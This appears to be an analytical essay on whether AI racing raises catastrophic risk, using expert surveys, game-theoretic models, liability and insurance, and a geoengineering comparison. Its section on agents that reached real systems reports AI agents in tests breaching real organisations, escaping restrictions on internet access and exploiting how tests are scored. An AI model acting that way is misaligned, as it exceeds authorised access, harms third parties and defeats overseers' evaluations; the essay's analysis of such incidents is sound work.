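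*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered questions anonymously between September and November 2025, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (95 per cent confidence interval: 12.0 to 21.6 per cent). The estimate fell to 7 per cent assuming companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

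The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars. The financial threshold is much lower, so the harm the experts had in mind need not be mass death.

The study also isn't evidence on whether competition weakens safety, because its questions were based on the premise that it does. The experts received a definition that described an AI race as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", and they estimated how much harm would follow. An expert who doubted the premise had no obvious way to say so, except by giving a low number.

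Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and the study asked people to rate a risk's severity only if they knew about that risk. Nine members of the panel reported working at a frontier AI company, where they might have seen how managers react to a rival's launch. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that domain experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. When the whole panel was asked for up to three top concerns, competition wasn't among the five most common answers.

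The experts' written reasons are more informative than the percentage. One expects market pressure to make companies release models even when they know serious harm is probable, and says car and chemical companies have done the same. Another thinks the industry could make the race less intense fairly easily, because no developer wants an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which would turn the public and regulators against all of them. This expert suggests that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but is less sure that states could do anything similar.

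Both experts could be right about different dangers. A company has good commercial reasons to prevent an accident that people would trace back to it, but much weaker reasons to prevent one that is unlikely to happen before its next product launch, or one so large that no court could make it pay for the damage.

### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked real organisations during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. One attack, on Hugging Face, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

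Racing is one possible explanation. Engineers under pressure may connect a test to the internet by mistake, skip the check that would have revealed the connection, or put off monitoring agents. Both companies took days or months to learn what their agents had done, which fits this explanation.

Ordinary error would explain it just as well. People misconfigure computer systems in hospitals and government offices that have no competitors. Monitoring many agents at once is new and difficult, and a company with plenty of time might still do it badly. Bengio and colleagues had warned months earlier that safety tests were becoming less reliable, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the Hugging Face attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.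 More cautious developers would also encounter such behaviour once their agents were this capable.

But without competition, they might have had such agents later. If competition led developers to build the agents a year earlier, it contributed to the attacks even if every engineer was as careful as possible. The incidents aren't enough to determine how much it contributed, because nobody knows how quickly a developer without rivals would have built the agents.

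### The pauses and a shelved release

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

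In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever these involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

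These decisions are the best evidence against the idea that a company in a race can't stop. OpenAI gave up weeks of work and a product launch while its rivals were still releasing models. Anthropic paused part of its training even though, six months earlier, it had dropped its general pledge to pause. Written policies may therefore be a poor guide to what companies do after a serious accident, since companies may act more or less cautiously than their policies require.

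But stopping after an accident is weak evidence of how careful a company was beforehand. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. A customer who asks an agent to tidy a database doesn't want it to explore the rest of the network, so a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Another attack could have led to lawsuits and stricter regulation.

The two companies paused at about the same time, which would have limited how far either fell behind the other. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for this. According to Gan's summary of their findings, firms can keep racing for ever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. The incidents may have convinced both companies that the risk was high, and because they happened in public, each company could see that the other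 was in trouble.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The next escape from restrictions happened on 20 September. A critic could reasonably conclude from these dates that OpenAI rushed. But the problem may also have been too hard to solve even in a few months, in which case a longer pause would have delayed the second incident without preventing it.

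### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too.

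Amodei's essay is useful testimony because he knows how decisions are made at a leading AI company. The commitments also follow the pattern that race models predict. Each company was willing to take a step alone that would barely slow it down, but neither promised to slow down whether or not others did. However, an executive who thought AI was dangerous for reasons unrelated to competition might make the same proposals, since slowing one company wouldn't slow the others. Amodei also has a commercial interest in any agreement that keeps rivals from overtaking Anthropic.

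### Data that would separate racing from error

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competition can affect the quality of developers' testing, their safety margins and their release dates, but researchers need to establish these effects in each setting. Liability or the commercial value of reliable systems may outweigh the pressure to hurry.

The most useful data would be records of how long each company tested each model, which tests it dropped and which faults it found after release. Researchers could compare these records with the dates of rivals' launches. Unexpected launches would be especially informative, because they increase the pressure on a company without making its own system harder to test.

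Suppose a company normally tests a model for 40 days but cuts this to 25 whenever a rival surprises it. If the models tested for 25 days have twice as many serious faults as those tested for 40, racing is probably to blame. If serious faults are equally common in both groups, the tests are probably inadequate.

A shorter testing period wouldn't be enough on its own to show that competition had weakened safety. OpenAI says it has built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, so a shorter period might reflect better tools. The comparison therefore needs to include faults as well as days of testing.

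Internal messages could help show whether competition contributed to a particular incident. If an engineer warned that a test was connected to the internet, and a manager went ahead because a competitor was about to launch, competition was a cause. If nobody noticed the connection, a mistake is the more likely explanation, although tired people under pressure also notice less. Investigators should also look for other reasons for haste, such as a promise to investors or a researcher's impatience to see a result.

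It would be harder to compare AI companies with developers that face little competition, such as university groups or government laboratories. Those developers' systems are usually less capable, so they may have fewer incidents for that reason alone. A better comparison would be how often both groups misconfigure similar tests.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han would be much easier to improve. Some players could race alone, to test whether having a rival makes people less careful. In other groups, a setback could take money from everyone, including people who had played Safe, to test whether players are even less careful when others share the loss.

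## When would competition in AI not raise risk?

Competition tends to make AI arrive sooner, but that is dangerous only if people would have used the extra time to make it safer. In Gan's model, a slower developer also runs each dangerous system for longer, and only what safety researchers learn during that time can offset the longer exposure.

Suppose a laboratory's current system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and switching to its next system carries a one-off risk of 40 per cent. Each month of safety research cuts the switching risk by about 8 per cent of its value, roughly the rate in Gan's baseline. Waiting a month then adds about 1 percentage point of risk and removes about 3. If the research doesn't reduce the switching risk, waiting only adds the 1 point. Waiting also raises total risk if the switching risk is 10 per cent instead of 40, because a month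 of research then removes only 0.8 points.

So delay helps only if researchers learn and enough of the danger is still to come. Gan assumes both, and in his baseline three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff comes in its last three months. If today's systems were as dangerous as any later ones, and moving from one system to the next added no risk, a slower takeoff would be riskier even if researchers kept learning.

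Slowing frontier AI might also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two reasons for this, although it opposes racing. The first is that researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over. The second is that more capable systems may do some of the safety research themselves.

The argument is strongest for dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built yet. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face already exist, and researchers could study them for a long time without building stronger ones. The argument also depends on companies using their better systems for safety work. OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the company disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly broke a promise to give the work 20 per cent of its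 computing power.

### Publishing everything at once

Laboratories race partly because they can keep what they learn to themselves. Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, so that all of them worked from the same knowledge.

No laboratory could then get ahead, because its research would advance its rivals as much as itself. With three laboratories, each would have a one in three chance of winning the prize, however hard it worked.

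A shared frontier would also remove the uncounted hazard. When three laboratories work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its earlier arrival but bears only a third of the hazard it adds. With a shared frontier, the same effort brings arrival forward by only a third as much, and the laboratory still bears a third of the hazard. Because the benefit and the hazard are now in proportion, the laboratory weighs them as a single owner of all three would. In Gan's model, the laboratories then slow to the speed the common rule would set, without anyone imposing it.

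In Gan's model, leaks make frontier AI safer because a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to make them. Leaks discourage solar companies in the same way, but fewer discoveries in solar power are a loss for everyone.

Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this in three ways. If a laboratory publishes after six months, it has a six-month head start, which brings back part of the contest. If it keeps some research private, it has a reason to hurry that research. And foreign rivals can read the findings without publishing their own, which his model leaves out. The leaks that the Lawfare article describes are a poor substitute for full publication, because they may help pursuers speed up while leaving the leader an advantage worth racing for.

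Gan's model also leaves out misuse, since the catastrophe in it is a loss of control. Someone who wants to build a weapon can read published findings as easily as a rival laboratory can, so full publication might end the race and still increase the danger from misuse.

### A danger large enough to stop both firms

Rivals may slow down without sharing anything if the danger frightens them enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's paper from September 2026, models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard $\lambda$, and a disaster ends the profits of both for good. Until then, firm $i$ earns

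$$\text{profit}_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's. The number $\alpha$ measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and the smaller number $\beta$ measures how much it loses from its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which the firms advance together along the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead, it waits for the other to catch up first. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and there are three regions:

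| Hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing |

To see where the limits come from, suppose a year at full speed adds one unit of capability, the safety threshold rises by half a unit a year, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.3. Racing instead of pacing then adds half a unit of capability a year. If both firms race, their yearly profit growth rises by about 5 percentage points. If one firm speeds up while its rival's path stays the same, its yearly profit growth rises by 20 points.

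If the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither has a reason to hold back. If it is above 20 per cent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the disaster it risks outweighs the growth it gives up. Between 5 and 20 per cent, both firms would rather pace, but neither wants to slow down alone, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

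A leader can choose to race even when racing is only slightly more profitable than slowing down. In one example with a moderate hazard, Fudenberg and Koh compare a leader that keeps racing with one that slows down until a rival that never slows has caught up. Slowing down lowers the leader's expected profits by only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make it race.

In the low-hazard region, the hazard is low only compared with the profits from racing. At a hazard of 4 per cent a year, the firms in the example race for ever, and the chance of a disaster within 20 years is about 55 per cent. They accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted some of the harm to society.

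The high-hazard region is more reassuring, but only if the firms know how high the hazard is. A firm that believed the hazard was 3 per cent when it was really 25 per cent would race. Pacing can also come too late, because firms already far above the threshold lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they keep racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle region. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, the rival can speed up unnoticed. In the example, six months of hidden racing gives the rival a lead of a quarter of a unit, which is as much as the safety threshold rises over the same period. Pacing can then last only if the gap between development and release is short enough.

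### Close races and capable laggards

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. When states compete, how far one is ahead of the other may matter as much as how dangerous the technology is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more capable version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

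States competing in AI can be compared to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. A runner who is somewhat behind can still win, but only by cheating.

An example with invented numbers shows why. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's victory at 1 minus the enmity between the two states. Suppose enmity is 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent with a careful deployment and 20 per cent with a careless one.

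| The state's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if careless | Value of being careful | Value of being careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Somewhat behind | 10% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Level | 49% | 55% | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Only the state that is somewhat behind does better by being careless. If enmity is 0.3 instead, being careful is worth 0.72 to that state and being careless 0.68, so it is careful too. This matches the main result of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The shared risk falls if the laggard catches up when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but it is lower if the laggard stays behind when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak. A capable laggard may also make the leader more reckless, because the leader wants to deploy before the laggard deploys carelessly.

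By contrast, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race is never safer when teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader gives up safety to keep the runner-up from gambling. Neither result is based on data about AI programmes, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

This matters for the United States, which since 2022 has subsidised chip factories at home and restricted exports of advanced chips to China. If Stafford and colleagues are right, the restrictions could lower the shared risk if they leave China far behind, but leaving it close behind and more hostile could make the risk higher than if the two countries were level.

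### The case for staying ahead

Many people who accept that an AI race is dangerous still want a particular competitor to win it. Some argue that if AI is coming anyway, it is better for a careful company to lead than a reckless one.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports the argument that a careful company should try to lead, because a company that is further ahead can take more care without being overtaken. But a company usually gets ahead by going faster, and its lead makes no one safer unless it uses the lead to be more careful. Each company may also believe that it is the careful one. If they all hurry for that reason, the race speeds up, and there is still no way to tell from the argument which company should win.

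Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct another version of the argument, about countries, from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing for it or probably will.

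On this view, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this leaves out the dangers of racing, which threaten the winner too. An AGI built in a hurry could escape control. Other countries could start a war to avoid being dominated, so racing becomes more dangerous the more convincing it is that the winner would dominate. Rapid change could also disrupt one institution after another until societies break down.

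Suppose that each country that races creates a danger that costs both of them 1.5 points. The payoffs to one country then change as follows:

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

Racing is now worthwhile only if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. They also argue that a country can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and cooperation, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

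The conclusion depends on how large the danger is. If each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by only 0.5 points, a country that races alone gets 3.5 points instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced, and the prisoner's dilemma remains. If the loss is 1 point, racing alone is no better than neither racing. So people who agree about how states behave can still disagree about racing because they disagree about how dangerous AGI is.

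The advantage of winning may also be smaller than the argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. If they are right, countries have less reason to race or to fear coming second.

### The fear of a single winner

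Advocates of racing reasonably fear that an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage in AI could abolish free elections far beyond its own borders. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse orders. A dictator with obedient AI systems might not need them, and such a regime could be much harder to overthrow than any in the past.

Suppose that racing raises the chance of an AI disaster by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by a hostile power by 20. Racing is then worthwhile for anyone who considers domination more than half as bad as the disaster. Many people would, especially if humanity could recover from the disaster, but fewer would if the disaster were human extinction. Nobody knows whether these numbers are close to correct.

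But victory for one's own side would also concentrate power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the dangers of racing that the group or individual controlling AGI could misuse it. In a democracy, that might be a president, a general or the head of a company, and after a complete victory no foreign rival would be strong enough to stop them.

The best reason to want competition at the frontier may be that when several developers have systems of similar strength, none of them can easily dominate the rest, even though their rivalry may make an accident more likely. This is a reason to keep any one developer from getting far ahead, so it doesn't support the case for a careful company or a democracy to win.

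### Customers, courts and insurers

Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't usually sell untested medicines. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If the same happened in AI, companies could race without sacrificing much safety.

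Customers reward safety when they can recognise it and suffer from its absence. A bank that buys an AI system to detect fraud will notice if the system keeps blocking legitimate payments, and it can switch to a competitor. The makers of such systems therefore compete partly on reliability. Courts can also protect people who aren't customers, such as a pedestrian injured because a car's brakes were faulty.

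Being first may also be worth less than companies think. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear. When these advantages are large, a company loses little by testing its product for another month.

These incentives are weakest for catastrophes. Customers can't inspect a complex AI system any more than airline passengers can inspect a plane's software, and developers may not know how it will fail. Customers usually learn about safety from past failures, which is too late if the first serious one is irreversible. Many of the victims would not be customers, so they couldn't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

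Liability also gives a company too little incentive to prevent damage that would exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth 500 billion dollars has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, but the company can lose at most 500 billion, so its expected loss is 5 billion. If it could remove the risk for 20 billion dollars, society would gain 80 billion, but the company would lose 15 billion. A competitor that skipped the expense would have 20 billion more to spend on developing AI faster.

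Insurers could make companies take more of this damage into account. They can inspect a developer, charge it more if it is careless and refuse to cover it if it ignores their standards. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce risk more than their coverage increases it. He finds that insurance has the most potential to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because the market does least to prevent them.

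However, insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout doesn't expect suitable insurance to appear without a law that requires it. He recommends a single specialised insurer for the few major developers, ideally one they own together. One of the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues suggested a similar jointly owned insurer. A single insurer may be better than several because competing insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers. Trout's employer insures AI and could benefit from such a law, though he says it did not fund the research.

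Even a good insurance law would leave gaps. Any policy has a limit, and the company would still have little reason to consider damage above it. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to use in setting premiums. No payment could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed most of them.

### Are the United States and China in the same race?

The case for an American race to AGI assumes that China is racing too. The United States has used the language of a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

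Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, so the two assessments are not independent. A government with a secret superintelligence programme would also try to look as if it had none.

Some of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI only if its main aim in developing frontier AI is to get there first. By that standard, a government that mainly wants AI to make its factories more productive is not racing, even if it spends a lot. But its companies may still be competing hard for customers and engineers.

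The United States and China both support their chip industries, and the United States stops companies that accept its subsidies from investing in new factories in China for the most advanced chips. But this competition doesn't show whether either country wants the chips for frontier AI, because the same chips can train a frontier system or run a translation service.

If China is not racing to AGI, the fear of losing to it is a poor reason for the United States to hurry. In the second payoff table above, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. Hurrying could also persuade China to start the race the United States fears. However, American companies would still compete with each other. Gan's three laboratories race without a foreign competitor, so a slower China would not by itself make them careful.

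### Competition in ordinary uses of AI

Many AI companies compete to sell programs that transcribe speech, detect fraud or read medical scans, rather than to build the most capable system. This competition looks much more like the competition between solar manufacturers. Customers get better and cheaper products, even when price wars hurt the companies' profits, and most failures are small enough for companies to learn from.

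A product can still harm people other than its buyer. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The court buys the software, but defendants are harmed if it is biased. Competition could make such software cheaper without making it fairer. However, regulators can examine a single-purpose tool more easily than a general-purpose system.

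Ordinary AI products also differ from solar panels in that they don't usually replace the source of the danger. A solar panel lowers climate risk when it displaces coal power. A better transcription program saves time, but it doesn't make an uncontrollable AI system less likely. Most competition between such products therefore leaves the shared risk roughly unchanged.

Competition for customers may raise risk if the revenue goes to frontier developers. A chip that serves a customer can't train a stronger system at the same time, but revenue from customers also pays for more chips and attracts investors. Gan's model leaves out this effect because it assumes that computing power grows at the same rate however much the laboratories earn.

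Competition in ordinary AI could displace some spending on frontier AI, much as solar farms displace coal. A hospital that subscribes to a frontier laboratory's general system may help to pay for the next one. If it instead buys a specialised program that reads scans just as well and was cheap to train, the laboratory loses a sale. But this works only if the specialised program doesn't run on a rented frontier system.

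## Which features decide whether a race helps or harms?

One short formula can describe both the race in solar panels and the race in frontier AI. The formula is this reference's own illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Two rivals, $i$ and $j$, each decide how much effort $x$ to put into a technology. Rival $i$ then receives

$$p(x_i - x_j) + s(x_i + x_j) - \frac{x_i^2}{2}$$

Here $p$ is the reward for each unit of lead, which one rival gains and the other loses. The shared effect, $s$, is what each unit of effort does to both rivals, whichever one makes it. The last term is the cost of effort, which rises faster than effort does.

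Each rival gains $p + s$ from another unit of effort and loses $x$, so it stops at $x = p + s$, whatever the other does. If the two could agree on a common level, $p$ would cancel out because neither would be ahead. Each unit would then bring $s$ to each rival, or $2s$ in total, so the best joint level is $x = 2s$. Effort can't be negative, so if either formula gives a negative number, the level is zero.

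| Shared effect $s$ | Reward for being ahead $p$ | Effort each chooses | Joint best effort | What each rival receives | What each would receive at the joint best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 17.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 18 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −16 | 0 |

When the shared effect is 3, rivals who don't care about being ahead do too little, because each ignores the benefit to the other. Some rivalry reduces this shortfall, and a $p$ of 3 would remove it exactly. When $p$ is 5, they do too much, as solar manufacturers may in a price war, but both are still better off than with no rivalry. Rivalry leaves them worse off than no rivalry only when $p$ is above 6.

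When the shared effect is −1, rivalry never helps. If $p$ is below 1, neither rival makes any effort, because the harm it would do itself outweighs the reward. If $p$ is 5, both race and each loses 16 points. Neither would do better by stopping alone, because it would lose 24 if the other carried on.

Gan's model of AI laboratories has similar parts. Who wins the prize depends only on the differences between the laboratories' arrival dates, so if every laboratory arrived a month earlier, their odds of winning would not change.

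The formula counts only the two rivals. Suppose two other countries make no effort but experience the same shared effect. With $s = 3$, the four countries together do best when each rival makes 12 units of effort, so even with $p = 5$ the rivals do too little. This is a reason to worry less about overshooting in clean energy, where most of the people who benefit live outside the leading countries.

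It also leaves out profits that don't depend on being ahead. If each unit of effort also earned a rival 3 points from customers, some effort would be worthwhile even with a shared effect of −1. The best effort level for the rivals jointly would be 1, but with a $p$ of 5 they would each choose 7.

### Most disputes about AI racing are about the sign of $s$

The shared effect is a benefit minus a hazard, $s = b - h$. Suppose everyone agrees that $p$ is 5 and that each unit of AI effort brings both rivals 4 points of benefit. Someone who estimates the hazard at 1 gets a shared effect of 3 and will see the race as slightly wasteful but far better than no AI, while someone who estimates it at 5 gets −1 and will want to stop.

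With a hazard of 3, the shared effect is 1 and the joint best is 2, so some AI development is good for both rivals. But they choose 6 and each ends with −6, which is worse than having no AI. A person can therefore want AI and still think this race does more harm than good, so the size of $p$ matters as well as the sign of $s$.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* credits Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Cowen, among others, with the familiar argument that a rival will press ahead if one firm slows down. This argument has no bearing on the sign of $s$. It explains why a rival would rather lose 16 points than 24, but both firms would prefer to lose none. Other critics of slowing down warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Their objection is about who would gain from a limit, and it could be right whether $s$ is positive or negative.

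Whether extra speed helps or harms can also depend on the current pace and on how long development has already been delayed. Gan's common rule cuts capability research to a tiny share of computing power but not to zero, because at a very slow pace the laboratories gain more from a little extra speed than they lose in added hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that, at present, another year of delay probably lowers the total risk to humanity, since AI is probably the largest single danger ahead. But as safety researchers have less left to learn, each year of delay would eventually add more risk from other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, than it removed from AI. On this view, delaying for centuries would be a mistake.

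### Seven conditions for a helpful race

For a race to help, $s$ has to be positive, someone has to pay for the effort, and the reward for being ahead has to go to real progress. Seven conditions make this more likely:

1. The product replaces the hazard. Each unit then removes danger that was already there, which makes $h$ negative. A product that is merely harmless leaves the shared risk as it was.
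2. Buyers want it for their own reasons. Their money keeps the effort going even if nobody cares about the shared risk.
3. Costs or knowledge spill over, so that one rival's effort makes the other's cheaper or more effective.
4. A rival's gain protects you. A Dutch sea wall protects only the Dutch, but if the Netherlands closes a coal plant, the sea rises a little less everywhere.
5. Quality can be measured. Otherwise, the reward goes to whoever looks ahead, and rivals may spend their effort on looking good.
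6. Failures stay local, so that people can learn from them and one rival's mistake doesn't ruin the other.
7. Dual use is low. If the same product also serves attackers, each unit adds to the hazard as well as the benefit.

| Condition | Solar panels and batteries | Frontier AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the hazard | Yes, as far as it displaces fossil fuels | No, the product may be the hazard | Kind |
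| Buyers want it anyway | Yes, for cheap power and transport | Yes, for useful work | Degree |
| Spillovers | Large through trade, less certain for know-how | Large through leaks and copying | Degree |
| A rival's gain protects you | Yes, through less warming | No, unless it helps with defence | Kind |
| Measurable quality | Good | Fair for ordinary tasks, poor for rare disasters | Degree |
| Local failures | Yes, such as a battery fire | Usually, but perhaps not the worst ones | Kind, if control can be lost |
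| Low dual use | Mostly, though batteries also power military drones | No | Degree |

Counting how many conditions a technology meets would be misleading. Strong demand and large spillovers increase the amount of effort or its effect, so they help only if the shared effect is positive. Frontier AI has both. If its shared effect is negative, they make matters worse, unless laboratories publish everything immediately and have nothing left to race for.

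Frontier AI might also meet the first condition by replacing other hazards, much as solar power replaces coal. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the argument that a safe superintelligent AI could detect and solve the problems that biotechnology and nanotechnology create, which would be a reason to build it before those technologies mature. This argument assumes that the AI is safe, which is what people disagree about. Sandberg leaves open whether the argument is correct and notes that superintelligence might bring new risks.

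How much further AI failures could spread than clean energy failures also depends on whether developers will always be able to switch off an AI system, which is disputed. Nobody has described a way for a faulty solar panel to endanger another continent. People who think developers will always be able to switch off an AI system would say the same about AI accidents, and would call the difference between the two industries one of degree.

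### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a good test of whether climate technologies are safer to race in than AI whatever their features, because it is a climate technology that fails several of the conditions. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spreading tiny particles in the stratosphere from aircraft.

There are already signs of competition over climate intervention. In *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles on the politics of the field, Lazard (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly appear to want a strategic edge. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million to develop sunlight-reflecting particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

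The shared effect of solar geoengineering may well be positive at first. The Salata Institute (2024), a climate institute at Harvard, reports that moderate amounts consistently reduce climate risks in models. Temperatures could start to fall within months, whereas solar panels only slow further warming.

But more is not always better. Suppose two countries would each be best off with half a degree of cooling. If each wants control and sprays enough for 0.4 degrees, the planet cools by 0.8 degrees. Even without a race, the country that wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone, because spraying is cheap compared with cutting emissions. Economists call this the "free driver" problem, as SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* explains.

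Reflective particles also mask the warming caused by carbon dioxide without stopping the gas from building up. If a war or financial collapse stopped the spraying after several decades, the masked warming would return very quickly. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) calls this "termination shock" the worst case. By contrast, shutting down a solar farm only ends its emissions savings.

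Races differ in whether a rival's success also protects you. Cooling from climate engineering spreads around the world, but if a country sprayed in only one hemisphere, the tropical rain belt would shift away from the cooler side, and some countries could lose much of their rain. The results would also be hard to measure. Thermometers can track the average temperature, but Lazard's collection notes that for some regions climate models give conflicting predictions about whether rainfall would rise or fall. Fast Company Middle East's *The global climate engineering race has begun* warns that governments could blame the spraying for a flood or hurricane regardless of the evidence.

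Private buyers have little self-interested reason to pay for solar geoengineering. The American start-up Make Sunsets sells "Cooling Credits" for balloons of sulphur dioxide, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), but someone who buys a credit won't notice any cooling. Large-scale spraying would need governments as customers, and they may want it for reasons other than the climate.

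Möller and Young (2026) argue in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* that a state can coerce others just by threatening to use the technology or withhold it. Many researchers doubt that anyone could use it as a weapon, because nobody can aim it at one region and it would hurt the user too. But states have threatened for decades to use nuclear weapons, which could also devastate the attacker. Möller and Young add that members of the US Congress, at hearings on solar geoengineering, have often asked whether rival powers are researching it rather than whether it could help the climate. If its value lies in having it before others do, countries might race to develop it and never use it.

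Sandberg uses geoengineering as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which one actor who wrongly thinks an action is a good idea can go ahead alone and affect everyone. SRM360 lists ten countries with the aerospace industry needed for large-scale spraying. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 65 per cent.

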